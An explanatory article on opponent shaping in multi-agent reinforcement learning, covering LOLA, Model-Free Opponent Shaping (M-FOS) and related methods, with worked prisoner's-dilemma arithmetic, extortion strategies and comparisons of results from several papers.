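# Model-free opponent shaping: learning to steer how other agents learn

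## Learning opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, and the LOLA rule

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Most learning agents treat the others' behavior as fixed and look for the best response to it. A shaper, an agent trained to do opponent shaping, also takes into account that the others are learning and that its actions now will affect how they behave later. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model-free version, M-FOS. It grew out of an earlier rule, LOLA, and an older puzzle about why learning agents so often fail to cooperate. Both are easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, the small game used for most of the field's first tests.

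### The game and the naive learner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. Later arithmetic is easier if we treat both players as starting the round at -2, with each act of cooperation lowering the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 2. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect, although both would prefer -1 to -2.

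The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) repeats this round many times, so players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A policy in the IPD is usually five numbers: the probability of cooperating on the first move, and the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Such a policy remembers only the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player who remembers only one round, because some one-round policy would have produced the same scores.

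The best-known policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its five numbers are 1, then 1, 0, 1, 0. Two tit-for-tat players earn -1 each per round, and two constant defectors earn -2 each. Both pairings are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Which equilibrium two players reach depends on how they learn.

The simplest learner improves its policy by small steps while treating the other player as fixed. Write θ1 and θ2 for the two policies, and V1(θ1, θ2) for player 1's expected total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones. A naive learner repeats the update

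θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇₁V1(θ1, θ2)

where ∇₁V1 is the gradient, the direction of change in θ1 that raises V1 fastest, and δ is the step size. Player 2 does the same with V2.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain why this tends to go badly. They consider policies that respond only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, and call p minus q the degree of reciprocity. If player 1 cooperates slightly more often, player 2's long-run rate of cooperation rises by that increase multiplied by player 2's reciprocity. With the payoffs used here, player 1 loses 1 for each extra unit of cooperation and gains 2 times that reciprocity, so cooperating more is worthwhile only if player 2's reciprocity exceeds one half. If p and q are drawn uniformly at random, this happens one time in eight.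 A freshly initialised learner therefore usually faces an opponent against whom cooperating more lowers its payoff, and it drifts towards defection. The other learner does likewise. Little pulls them back, because a learner's incentive to adjust its reply to cooperation shrinks as the other player's rate of cooperation falls, and by now that rate is close to zero.

The experiments mostly agree. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced LOLA, ran 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients and found an average reward of -1.98 per round, close to the -2 of mutual defection. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) trained hundreds of fixed pairs with five-number policies and different payoffs. The average again settled close to the mutual-defection payoff, though a few pairs reached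 full cooperation.

Selfish learners don't always end up defecting. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that where two payoff-climbing learners end up depends on where they start. For payoffs like the ones here, the only possible end points are full defection and full cooperation. The outcome also depends on whether learners keep the same partner. When McAvoy and colleagues reshuffled partners before every learning step, the whole population came to cooperate, though every member was still selfish. The type of learner matters too. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves a result about Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. If the starting estimates are optimistic enough and the learning rate is small enough, the learners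 move from constant defection to Pavlov, a cooperative policy that keeps its move after a good round and switches after a bad one.

### Extortion

A naive learner changes its policy in the direction that increases its own payoff, and a player who knows this can choose a policy that determines which direction that is. Press and Dyson described an extreme case, the extortion policy, which makes cooperation the other player's best reply while giving the extorter a fixed, larger share of the gains over mutual defection.

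After each round, the extorter starts from a cooperation probability of 1 if it has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, and adjusts it using both players' gains over -2. The adjustment is the extorter's gain minus the other player's gain multiplied by an extortion factor, with the result scaled by a small constant. Suppose the factor is 3 and the constant is 0.1. After CC, both players have gained 1, so the adjustment is 0.1 × (1 - 3) = -0.2 and the probability falls from 1 to 0.8. After CD, the extorter has lost 1 and the other player has gained 2, so the adjustment is 0.1 × (-1 - 6) = -0.7 and the probability falls from 1 to 0.3. After DC, those gains are reversed, so the adjustment is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the probability rises from 0 to 0.5. After DD, neither player has gained anything, so the probability stays at 0.

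Press and Dyson used determinants to prove that such a policy ties the two scores together, but there is a quicker way to see it. Over a long game the extorter's rate of cooperation settles down, so the changes in it must average to zero. The policy makes those changes proportional to the extorter's gain minus three times the other player's gain, so that difference must also average to zero. The extorter therefore gains, on average, exactly three times as much as the other player, whatever the other player does.

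Suppose the other player always cooperates. Only CC and DC can then occur, and the extorter's cooperation rate x satisfies x = 0.8x + 0.5(1 - x), which gives x = 5/7. The extorter earns -1 in five rounds out of seven and 0 in the other two, or about -0.71 on average. The constant cooperator earns -1 in five rounds and -3 in two, or about -1.57. The extorter gains 9/7 relative to -2, and the cooperator gains 3/7.

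The victim's best reply is to cooperate fully, even though any increase in its cooperation raises the extorter's gain by three times as much as its own. Fixing the ratio of the gains also fixes the ratio of the cooperation rates, so in the long run this extorter cooperates exactly 5/7 as often as its victim. If the victim cooperates at rate y, it gives up y and receives 2 × (5/7)y, a net gain of (3/7)y over mutual defection. This gain is largest at y = 1.

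The threshold of one half applies here too, and a ratio of 5/7 is well above it. A factor of 1 gives a ratio of 1 and includes tit-for-tat, the fair member of the family. As the factor grows, the ratio falls towards one half, where the victim no longer has a reason to cooperate, and this limits how greedy a strategy can be.

The victim doesn't need to understand what is going on. Even if it always defects, it can raise its payoff against this extorter by cooperating slightly more. In Press and Dyson's simulations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5, learners that changed their strategy in small steps to raise their own payoff all ended up giving the extorter its best possible score. Press and Dyson had no general proof that this must happen. They noted that extortion can fail if the victim realises that the extorter could change its policy. Such a player may refuse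 to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, and wait for better terms. Extortion also fails when two extorters meet, because they end up with no surplus to divide, as Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) note in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*.

### The LOLA rule

Press and Dyson derived their extorter's policy algebraically, and it stays fixed during play. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is meant to let a learner discover for itself how to influence the other player while both are still learning.

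A naive learner climbs V1(θ1, θ2), its reward against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA learner climbs its reward against the policy the opponent will have after its next update:

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

It assumes that the opponent is naive, so that the update is Δθ2 = η ∇₂V2(θ1, θ2), with η the opponent's step size. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇₂V1(θ1, θ2)

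The added product is the opponent's step multiplied by the effect of such a step on player 1's reward. Player 1 now differentiates this with respect to its own policy, and both factors of the product depend on θ1. Differentiating ∇₂V1 yields a term that adapts to where the opponent is heading. Differentiating Δθ2 yields a term that changes where the opponent is heading. Foerster and colleagues dropped the former and kept the latter, which leaves the LOLA update:

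θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇₁V1 + δη (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2

The first term is the naive update. The second is a second-order correction, which is responsible for all of the shaping. Its factor ∇₂V1 describes which changes in the opponent's policy would help player 1, and the matrix ∇₁∇₂V2 describes how a change in player 1's policy would alter the gradient that the opponent is about to follow. Their product pushes player 1 towards policies that lead the opponent, in pursuing its own reward, to take a step that helps player 1.

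In the IPD, player 1 benefits when the opponent cooperates more, and the opponent has more incentive to cooperate the more player 1 reciprocates. Roughly speaking, the correction should therefore reward answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, even while the naive part of the update still pushes player 1 towards defecting.

Foerster and colleagues found this in 50 training runs with exact gradients. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of -1.06 per round, against -1.98 for naive pairs, and were scored as playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Naive pairs scored 20.8% on the same measure, probably because a defector and a tit-for-tat player make the same move in some situations. It is unlikely that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, since that would have raised their average reward to about -1.8. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled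 play, their tit-for-tat score fell to 66.4% and their average reward to -1.17, which is still far above the reward for mutual defection.

If an agent can get more reward by shaping a naive learner, it might also get more by shaping a LOLA learner, which could lead to an arms race. Foerster and colleagues tested this with a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA and differentiates through the opponent's update. This requires third-order derivatives, which are manageable in the IPD because the exact reward function is available. With a step size of 0.5, the average rewards per round were as follows, with the row player's first.

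| | against naive | against LOLA | against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | -1.99, -1.99 | -1.54, -1.28 | -1.46, -1.46 |
| LOLA | -1.28, -1.54 | -1.04, -1.04 | -1.14, -1.17 |

A player whose opponent uses LOLA earns -1.54 by learning naively, -1.04 by also using LOLA, and -1.17 by using second-order LOLA. Because LOLA is the best of these three replies, "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" suggests that two agents using LOLA are in a stable equilibrium among local, gradient-based learning rules.

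Three rules in one game at one step size are limited evidence for such a broad suggestion. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" acknowledges this, offers no proof, and leaves to future work whether an adversary using global search instead of gradients could exploit a LOLA learner. Lu and colleagues later found that M-FOS could. The table supports only the narrower claim that adding one more layer of the same kind of reasoning gained nothing against LOLA.

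### What LOLA takes for granted

Lu and colleagues objected that LOLA and related methods look only a step or so ahead, need access to the opponent's internals, and assume the opponent is naive even when it is another shaper.

LOLA's derivation accounts only for how its policy will affect the opponent's next update, whereas a more patient player might accept poor rewards for a while to steer the opponent towards more profitable behavior. The obvious remedy is to simulate more of the opponent's steps. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a later form of LOLA that differentiates through a series of naive updates. Two such agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but their rewards collapsed when they looked many steps ahead. The agents had been trying to extort each other, not simply defecting.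 When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and let a fresh naive learner train against it, the policy extorted the learner.

Their explanation is that LOLA's simulated opponent starts from the real opponent's current policy. After a few simulated steps, it still resembles the real opponent, which is also a shaper and will not simply give in, so LOLA has less incentive to extort. After many steps, the simulated opponent has become an ordinary naive learner, which is easy to exploit. If this is right, LOLA's short lookahead is part of the reason two LOLA agents cooperate, and simply extending it is not a solution.

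A more practical objection is that LOLA needs information about the opponent that is rarely available. Its update contains derivatives of the opponent's reward with respect to the opponent's own parameters, so player 1 has to know the opponent's policy, reward function and way of learning. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the policy from observed play in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time with full access, but only around 60% with estimated opponents, not far above naive learners, which collect coins indiscriminately. LOLA also needs second derivatives, and estimates of these from sampled play tend to be noisy.

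LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. In the IPD this does little visible harm. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents a game in which the harm is clear. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. The bicycle moves properly only if the forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards, so the losses to be minimised are (x + y)² - 2x and (x + y)² - 2y. Ordinary gradient descent stops at any point where x + y = 1, and the two losses there sum to zero. LOLA riders move away from such a point because each pushes harder, expecting the other to yield, and neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". At a learning rate of 0.1, the riders settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 each.

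Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a cautious variant called LookAhead. LookAhead adapts to where the opponent is heading, using a term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, but leaves out the shaping term. It converges reliably but mostly defects in the IPD. Stable Opponent Shaping adds the shaping term back with a weight between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step. The weight shrinks when shaping would turn the update against LookAhead's direction. It also shrinks when the ordinary gradients are nearly zero, a sign that a resting point is close. They proved that, with small enough learning rates, the method converges to stable resting points when it starts near them. In their experiments it avoided the tandem failure and matched LOLA's tit-for-tat in the IPD.

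Stable Opponent Shaping addresses the convergence failures but not the three objections. It still looks one step ahead, differentiates through the opponent's update, and assumes the opponent is naive. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls both it and LOLA "fundamentally inconsistent" because they assume a naive opponent. Assuming a LOLA opponent instead repeats the error one level up, since an opponent that reasons the same way is no longer a plain LOLA learner. Lu and colleagues therefore stopped differentiating through the opponent and trained the shaper by trial and error over a long stretch of the opponent's learning.

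## The meta-game and how M-FOS learns to play it

Training a shaper by trial and error requires an environment in which the opponent learns in response to what the shaper does. Lu and colleagues built such an environment, which they call the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is a whole episode of an ordinary game, such as the IPD, which they call the inner game.

### The rules of the meta-game

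Let player 1 be the shaper, and write θ1(t) and θ2(t) for the two players' policies in episode t. Like any problem in reinforcement learning, the meta-game has a state, an observation, an action, a reward and a transition:

- The state before episode t is the pair of policies from the episode before, θ1(t-1) and θ2(t-1).
- The observation is whatever the shaper can see of that state, which may be both policies or only a record of play.
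- The action is the shaper's inner policy for the coming episode, θ1(t).
- The reward is the shaper's total reward in that episode, V1(θ1(t), θ2(t)).
- The transition is the opponent's learning rule, which turns θ2(t-1) into θ2(t), possibly with some randomness.

A meta-policy takes what the shaper has observed and produces its next inner policy. Any rule for updating a policy fits this description. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, point out that naive learning and LOLA are both meta-policies, each with a formula fixed in advance. M-FOS puts a neural network in the formula's place and adjusts the network's weights to maximise the shaper's summed reward over a run of T episodes. Training goes like this:

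1. Give both players fresh random policies.
2. Play an episode and record the shaper's reward.
3. Let the opponent update its policy by its own learning rule, while the meta-policy chooses the shaper's next inner policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run is over.
5. Adjust the meta-policy's weights to raise the total reward of such runs, and go back to step 1.

The opponent learns during a run, but the reset erases what it learned. The meta-policy's weights change only after a run ends, so over many runs M-FOS learns how this kind of opponent learns.

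In the IPD each policy is five numbers, so the meta-policy takes in ten numbers and outputs five. It is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. A formula gives the exact expected reward for any pair of policies, so no rounds are played. A run lasts 100 episodes, and a naive opponent takes one gradient step per episode.

Two details of step 3 help the shaper a good deal. Both players move at the same time, so the naive opponent takes the step that would have helped against the policy the shaper is just leaving. The shaper can also jump to any five probabilities, while the opponent can take only one gradient step. Cooijmans and colleagues object to these jumps. In their view, M-FOS learns to *act* with awareness of the opponent's learning but doesn't itself learn in any usual sense, since it derails naive and LOLA learners with arbitrarily fast changes of policy. Their own method estimates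 the long-run value of each pair of policies and moves the shaper a small step up the gradient of that value. It still found extortion in the IPD, so exploiting a learner doesn't require sudden jumps. However, the method requires access to both players' parameters.

### Why early sacrifices pay

Unlike LOLA's one-step lookahead, the meta-game's objective counts every episode of the run, and this changes which first moves are worth making.

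Against an opponent that starts out cooperating at random half the time, constant defection earns the shaper -1 per round and tit-for-tat earns -1.5. But a naive learner that faces constant defection soon learns to defect, and the shaper's reward then falls towards -2. Tit-for-tat earns less at first, but it gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily later episodes count. In one of their two training methods, Lu and colleagues discounted each episode by a factor of 0.99 relative to the one before, which gives the first 20 episodes a total weight of about 18 and the other 80 a weight of about 45. Gaining a little over 0.2 points per round in the last 80 episodes therefore makes up for losing half a point per round in the first 20.

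M-FOS found a plan of this kind. In one run that Lu and colleagues plotted, it played roughly tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the opponent was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one. The opponent kept adjusting to whichever policy it had just faced.

### Another game called the meta-game

The literature also uses "meta-game" for a different game, in which each player's action is an entire learning algorithm. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024), a theoretical study of repeated games, uses the term this way, and the payoff is the average reward that the two algorithms produce. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) likewise treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a one-shot game with mean rewards as payoffs. "Algorithm-choice game" is a clearer name for it. The rewards that Foerster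 and colleagues measured for naive learning, LOLA and second-order LOLA form a small game of this kind.

A player in the algorithm-choice game moves once, before any learning starts, while the shaper in the M-FOS meta-game moves 100 times and sees how the opponent has changed between moves. The trained meta-policy is then one more option in the algorithm-choice game. Training only makes it a good reply to the learner it trained against, which doesn't settle whether two players would both choose it.

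### Two implementations

In the IPD and other matrix games, Lu and colleagues let the meta-policy see both players' full policies. Every opponent they tested updates based only on the players' current policies, so the shaper needs no other information and can use a network without memory.

Lu and colleagues trained this network in two ways. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes choices followed by high reward more likely while limiting the size of each update. The other was a genetic algorithm, which scores 2,048 candidate networks, keeps the best one, makes new candidates by adding random noise to its weights, and repeats. They report the better of the two results for each opponent. In the IPD, PPO did better against naive learners, and the genetic algorithm did better against LOLA.

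This design is impractical when the policies are neural networks, because the meta-policy would have to take in thousands of weights and output thousands more. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues therefore split the shaper into two recurrent networks, which have memory. After each episode, the meta-policy processes a batch of recorded games and produces a short list of numbers, the conditioning vector. The inner policy takes this vector as an extra input and plays the next episode. The meta-policy thus adjusts the behavior of a single inner policy instead of producing a new one each time. The inner policy's memory lets it respond to the opponent within an episode and resets at the end. PPO trains both networks together, over runs of 16 episodes with 16 moves each.

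### What "model-free" means

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains "model-free" as shaping without an explicit model of the opponent's behaviour. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model-free method learns by trial and error, without a description of how its environment will respond. Here the environment includes a learning opponent. M-FOS doesn't differentiate through the opponent's update or need the formula for it, so it avoids both LOLA's second derivatives and LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent.

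M-FOS needs some information about the opponent. The matrix-game version sees the opponent's exact policy before every move, which a player in a real negotiation could not expect. The Coin Game version doesn't see the policy, but *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both players' rewards among the things that version observes.

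M-FOS also needs a great many opponents to practise on. With PPO in the IPD, one batch holds 4,096 parallel runs of 100 episodes, or about 410,000 learning steps by opponents. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS, the version that learns partly by playing another M-FOS agent took around 2.8 million runs in the IPD. Each run resets the opponent to one that has learned nothing. No real competitor will start over millions of times, so in practice the shaper has to train against simulated learners, and choosing the simulation means making an assumption about how the real opponent learns. That assumption is now in the training set-up instead of the update rule, which at least makes it easier to vary. Such shapers also need retraining for every new game, as Lee and colleagues note.

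### How hard the meta-game is to search

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked how much experience a shaper needs before its meta-policy is provably close to the best one. M-FOS is hard to analyse because its states and actions are continuous. They therefore laid a grid over the possible policies to make the meta-game finite, and replaced the neural network with R-MAX, which explores by assuming the maximum reward for anything it has tried too few times.

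The number of steps in the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of situations and actions in the inner game. As a rough example, if each of the ten probabilities in the IPD can take only ten values, there are 10¹⁰ meta-states, with 10⁵ possible next policies in each. The bound grows with the number of meta-states squared times the number of possible next policies, which comes to 10²⁵ here.

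If the shaper sees past play instead of policies, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the history. In one-shot matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the theory predicts that each extra step of history multiplies the experience needed by 16. Fung and colleagues tested histories of two, three and four steps and found growth consistent with this. They could not test the version in which the shaper sees policies, because its table did not fit in memory even for this small game.

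These are upper bounds for a simplified stand-in, and they cover only the shaping of naive learners. The stand-in must visit every cell of its grid, while a neural network can apply what it learns about one policy to similar ones. At 100 episodes each, the 2.8 million runs that Lee and colleagues needed come to 280 million steps, which is a lot of computation but far less than 10²⁵. Given the bound, nobody should expect the matrix-game design to scale as it stands, but this is no reason to doubt the results in small games.

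### One network instead of two

The Coin Game design has a different weakness. A shaper needs to remember what has happened in the current episode, so that it can answer a defection, and how the opponent has changed between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, call the first kind of memory "history" and the second "context". M-FOS keeps the two in separate networks and has to learn two sets of choices, the conditioning vector and the moves themselves.

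Their method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network with no separate meta-policy. The network plays every move and carries its memory across episodes, clearing it only when the run ends and a new opponent arrives. Its memory of earlier episodes changes how it plays the next one, which serves the same purpose as choosing a new inner policy.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the longer memory matters by having an opponent in the IPD stop learning after two episodes. At that point, the shaper should stop shaping and exploit the opponent's fixed policy. SHAPER averaged -0.8 per round, while a version whose memory they cleared between episodes averaged -1.25.

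They then compared the designs in a harder game, a grid world where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When agents meet, the mix of coins each one holds sets its chance of cooperating. All rewards are per episode, against naive learners.

| Shaper | Training method | Shaper's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | PPO | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| M-FOS | evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
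| SHAPER | evolution strategies | 22.4 | 21.5 |

Two naive learners earned about 5.6 each. Evolution strategies, like the genetic algorithm, try random changes to a network's weights and favour those that raise the total reward of a run. Switching M-FOS from PPO to this method improved its score by about as much as merging the two networks did afterwards. So about half of the gap between the original M-FOS and SHAPER is due to the two-level architecture, and the rest is due to the training method.

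Khan and colleagues also cast doubt on the Coin Game as a test. A shaper with no memory beyond the current position did about as well as SHAPER. The position often shows what just happened, since two agents and a coin on the same square usually mean that one of them has defected. Trained shapers could also grab every coin before a new opponent had learned to move properly, which stopped the opponent from learning at all. A good score in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that M-FOS can follow an opponent's learning from play alone.

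### The minibatch bias

PPO's poor performance may be related to an error that Meulemans and colleagues found in the M-FOS update. The error concerns how much credit an action gets for its consequences.

Learners that estimate gradients from play usually play a minibatch of B games in parallel and average the estimates before each update. A shaper's action in one game therefore influences the opponent's next update only about 1/B as much as it would if the opponent learned from that game alone. But the updated opponent then plays in all B games, so this smaller influence affects the shaper's reward in each of them, while the action's immediate reward comes from only one game.

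Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely in proportion to the return credited to it. If the aim is the average return over the B games, the correct credit is

(1/B) × (rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/B) × (all later episodes, summed over the B games)

This is the core of COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), the method that Meulemans and colleagues propose. The M-FOS paper doesn't explain how M-FOS handles minibatches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its update rule from the published code. That rule has the same second term but lacks the factor 1/B in the first, so the current episode gets B times the weight it should.

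Suppose B is 16, and a defection gains the shaper 1 point now but makes the opponent less cooperative, which later loses the shaper 0.1 points in each of the 16 games. Overall, the defection loses 0.6 points. COALA-PG credits it with 1/16 - 0.1, or about -0.04, and makes it less likely. The M-FOS rule credits it with 1 - 0.1 = 0.9 and makes it more likely. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the rule is wrong on average. The larger the minibatch, the less weight the rule gives to shaping relative to immediate reward.

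Meulemans and colleagues tested both rules in the IPD with minibatches of 16, using recurrent networks that take in the whole history of play. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents first got their opponents to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the run, while agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. In groups that mixed naive learners with shapers, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, while the groups trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting.

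Lu and colleagues reached cooperation with the M-FOS rule, but they used five-number policies and exact expected rewards. The opponent's update in that setting uses no sampled minibatch, so the missing factor causes no distortion. The genetic algorithm and evolution strategies should also avoid the problem, because they score a whole run without assigning credit to individual actions. The criticism therefore applies to M-FOS trained by policy gradients on sampled play, which is the version meant for larger games. However, Meulemans and colleagues tested only the M-FOS update rule, which they ran on a single network in the style of SHAPER.

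A correct gradient still doesn't guarantee a good all-round player. When Lee and colleagues entered their own reconstruction of COALA-PG in an IPD tournament with eight other methods, it came last, well behind the matrix-game version of M-FOS. They had trained it only to shape naive learners, and most of its opponents in the tournament weren't naive learners.

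## Which learning algorithms exploit which

Lu and colleagues ran M-FOS against the naive learner, LOLA, and their own baseline, M-MAML. M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then takes the same gradient steps as a naive learner. The table gives the row player's average reward per round in the IPD, with the best score in each column in bold.

| | against naive | against LOLA | against M-MAML | against M-FOS |
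|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | **-0.51** | **-0.73** | **-0.67** | **-1.01** |
| Naive | -1.98 | -1.52 | -1.28 | -2.14 |
| LOLA | -1.30 | -1.09 | -1.04 | -2.09 |
| M-MAML | -1.25 | -1.15 | -1.17 | -1.86 |

M-FOS scored above -1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against all three opponents. No other learner did so against any opponent. The naive learner and LOLA scored below -2 against M-FOS, so both would have done better by always defecting.

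Since a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, the two players' scores determine how often each cooperated. By this calculation, the naive learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds against M-FOS, which cooperated in only about 40%. LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds against M-FOS, which cooperated in about 36%. In both cases M-FOS cooperated less than half as often as its opponent, whereas one half is the lowest ratio an extorter with a fixed strategy can reach against a rational victim.

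### Extortion and switching

M-FOS gets past that limit because a gradient learner adapts slowly. M-FOS alternates between extortion and defection. Its extortion-like policy gives the opponent a reason to cooperate more. When M-FOS switches to defection, the opponent is still cooperating most of the time and earns close to -3 per round. The opponent's next gradient step moves it only part of the way towards defecting, and M-FOS then returns to extortion, which makes cooperation worthwhile again.

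Lu and colleagues checked this explanation with an opponent that has no such lag. It sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged -0.71 against it. When they plotted the payoffs that different opponents would get against M-FOS's policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do for Press and Dyson's extorters. The score happens to match what an extorter with a factor of 3 earns from a full cooperator, although Lu and colleagues don't report a factor. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the researchers had not expected M-FOS to rediscover extortion.

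M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. This result answers a question Foerster and colleagues had left open, whether global search could exploit LOLA. With PPO, M-FOS earned -1.03 and LOLA -1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. Against the naive learner, PPO found a harsher strategy than the genetic algorithm, which earned -0.745 and left its opponent with -1.69.

M-FOS also won in matching pennies, where two competent players should average 0. It earned between 0.19 and 0.22 per round against the three other learners by leading their policies through a cycle and staying a step ahead. LOLA gradually settled into the equilibrium against a naive learner. In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's -24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. The Coin Game result is weaker evidence of shaping, for the reasons Khan and colleagues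 gave.

### Choosing an algorithm

The IPD scores can also be used as payoffs in a game where each player chooses one of four learning algorithms. Lu and colleagues didn't analyse them this way, so the analysis below is calculated from their reported scores.

M-FOS has the best score in every column, so it is the best choice whatever the other player chooses, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose M-FOS. With PPO's scores alone, M-FOS would still be the best choice against every opponent, but a player facing M-FOS would lose only 0.01 by choosing LOLA instead.

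The results differ in Chicken, where each player either swerves or drives straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100.

| | against naive | against LOLA | against M-MAML | against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | **0.97** | -0.94 | **0.86** | -0.01 |
| Naive | 0.00 | -0.97 | -0.27 | -1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | -85.96 | 0.40 | **0.87** |
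| M-MAML | 0.27 | **-0.42** | -0.15 | -1.08 |

LOLA is the best reply to M-FOS, M-MAML is the best reply to LOLA, and M-FOS is the best reply to M-MAML. No pair of choices is stable, because at least one player can always do better by switching. LOLA causes the cycle. After a single update from most random starting policies, it drives straight with high probability and relies on the other player to give way. Most learners do, but two LOLA agents crash in about 86% of rounds.

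M-MAML does better than M-FOS against LOLA because it chooses its first policy and can influence LOLA before the first update. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy. When Lu and colleagues let it learn its first policy too, it scored 0.5 against LOLA, and LOLA's score fell to -1.5. If the other scores stay as they are, this removes the cycle and makes M-FOS the best reply to everything again. But Lu and colleagues report results for the improved version only against LOLA, so we don't know how two such agents would score against each other. In Chicken, that is the score most likely to change.

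A bigger problem with reading the tables this way is that Lu and colleagues trained a separate M-FOS agent for each opponent, so "M-FOS" in the table isn't one algorithm. A player who picks it in effect moves second, using whatever turns out to work against the opponent's choice. Naive learning and LOLA are themselves meta-policies, so a perfectly trained M-FOS agent could not do worse than either of them against the same opponent from the same start. Its place at the top of the IPD columns therefore shows mainly that the training worked, not that a player who has to commit to one trained agent in advance should choose M-FOS. A fairer test would fix the agent before anyone knows its opponents, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues did in their 2026 tournament.

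### What a regret guarantee protects

A separate line of theory concerns how much a player can gain from knowing that its opponent is learning. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a learner that repeatedly plays a game with a finite set of actions against an "optimiser" that plans ahead. The learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned over the whole history minus what the learner earned. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the other player does.

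The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild conditions, an optimiser that knows the game can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing that mix, or one very near it, long enough for the learner to learn its best reply.

Sometimes the optimiser can get more. In the following example from Deng and colleagues, the optimiser chooses the row, its payoff is listed first, and ε is a very small positive number.

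| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 0. The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. Many standard no-regret algorithms favour the action with the highest total payoff so far. Against such a learner, the optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The optimiser then switches to Bottom, and Left's total soon falls below Right's. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is so low after the first half that it needs the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right, and the optimiser earns 2 in nearly every remaining round, or about 1 per round over the whole game. M-FOS exploits a similar delay when it switches policies, although that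 delay comes from small gradient steps and not from a long memory.

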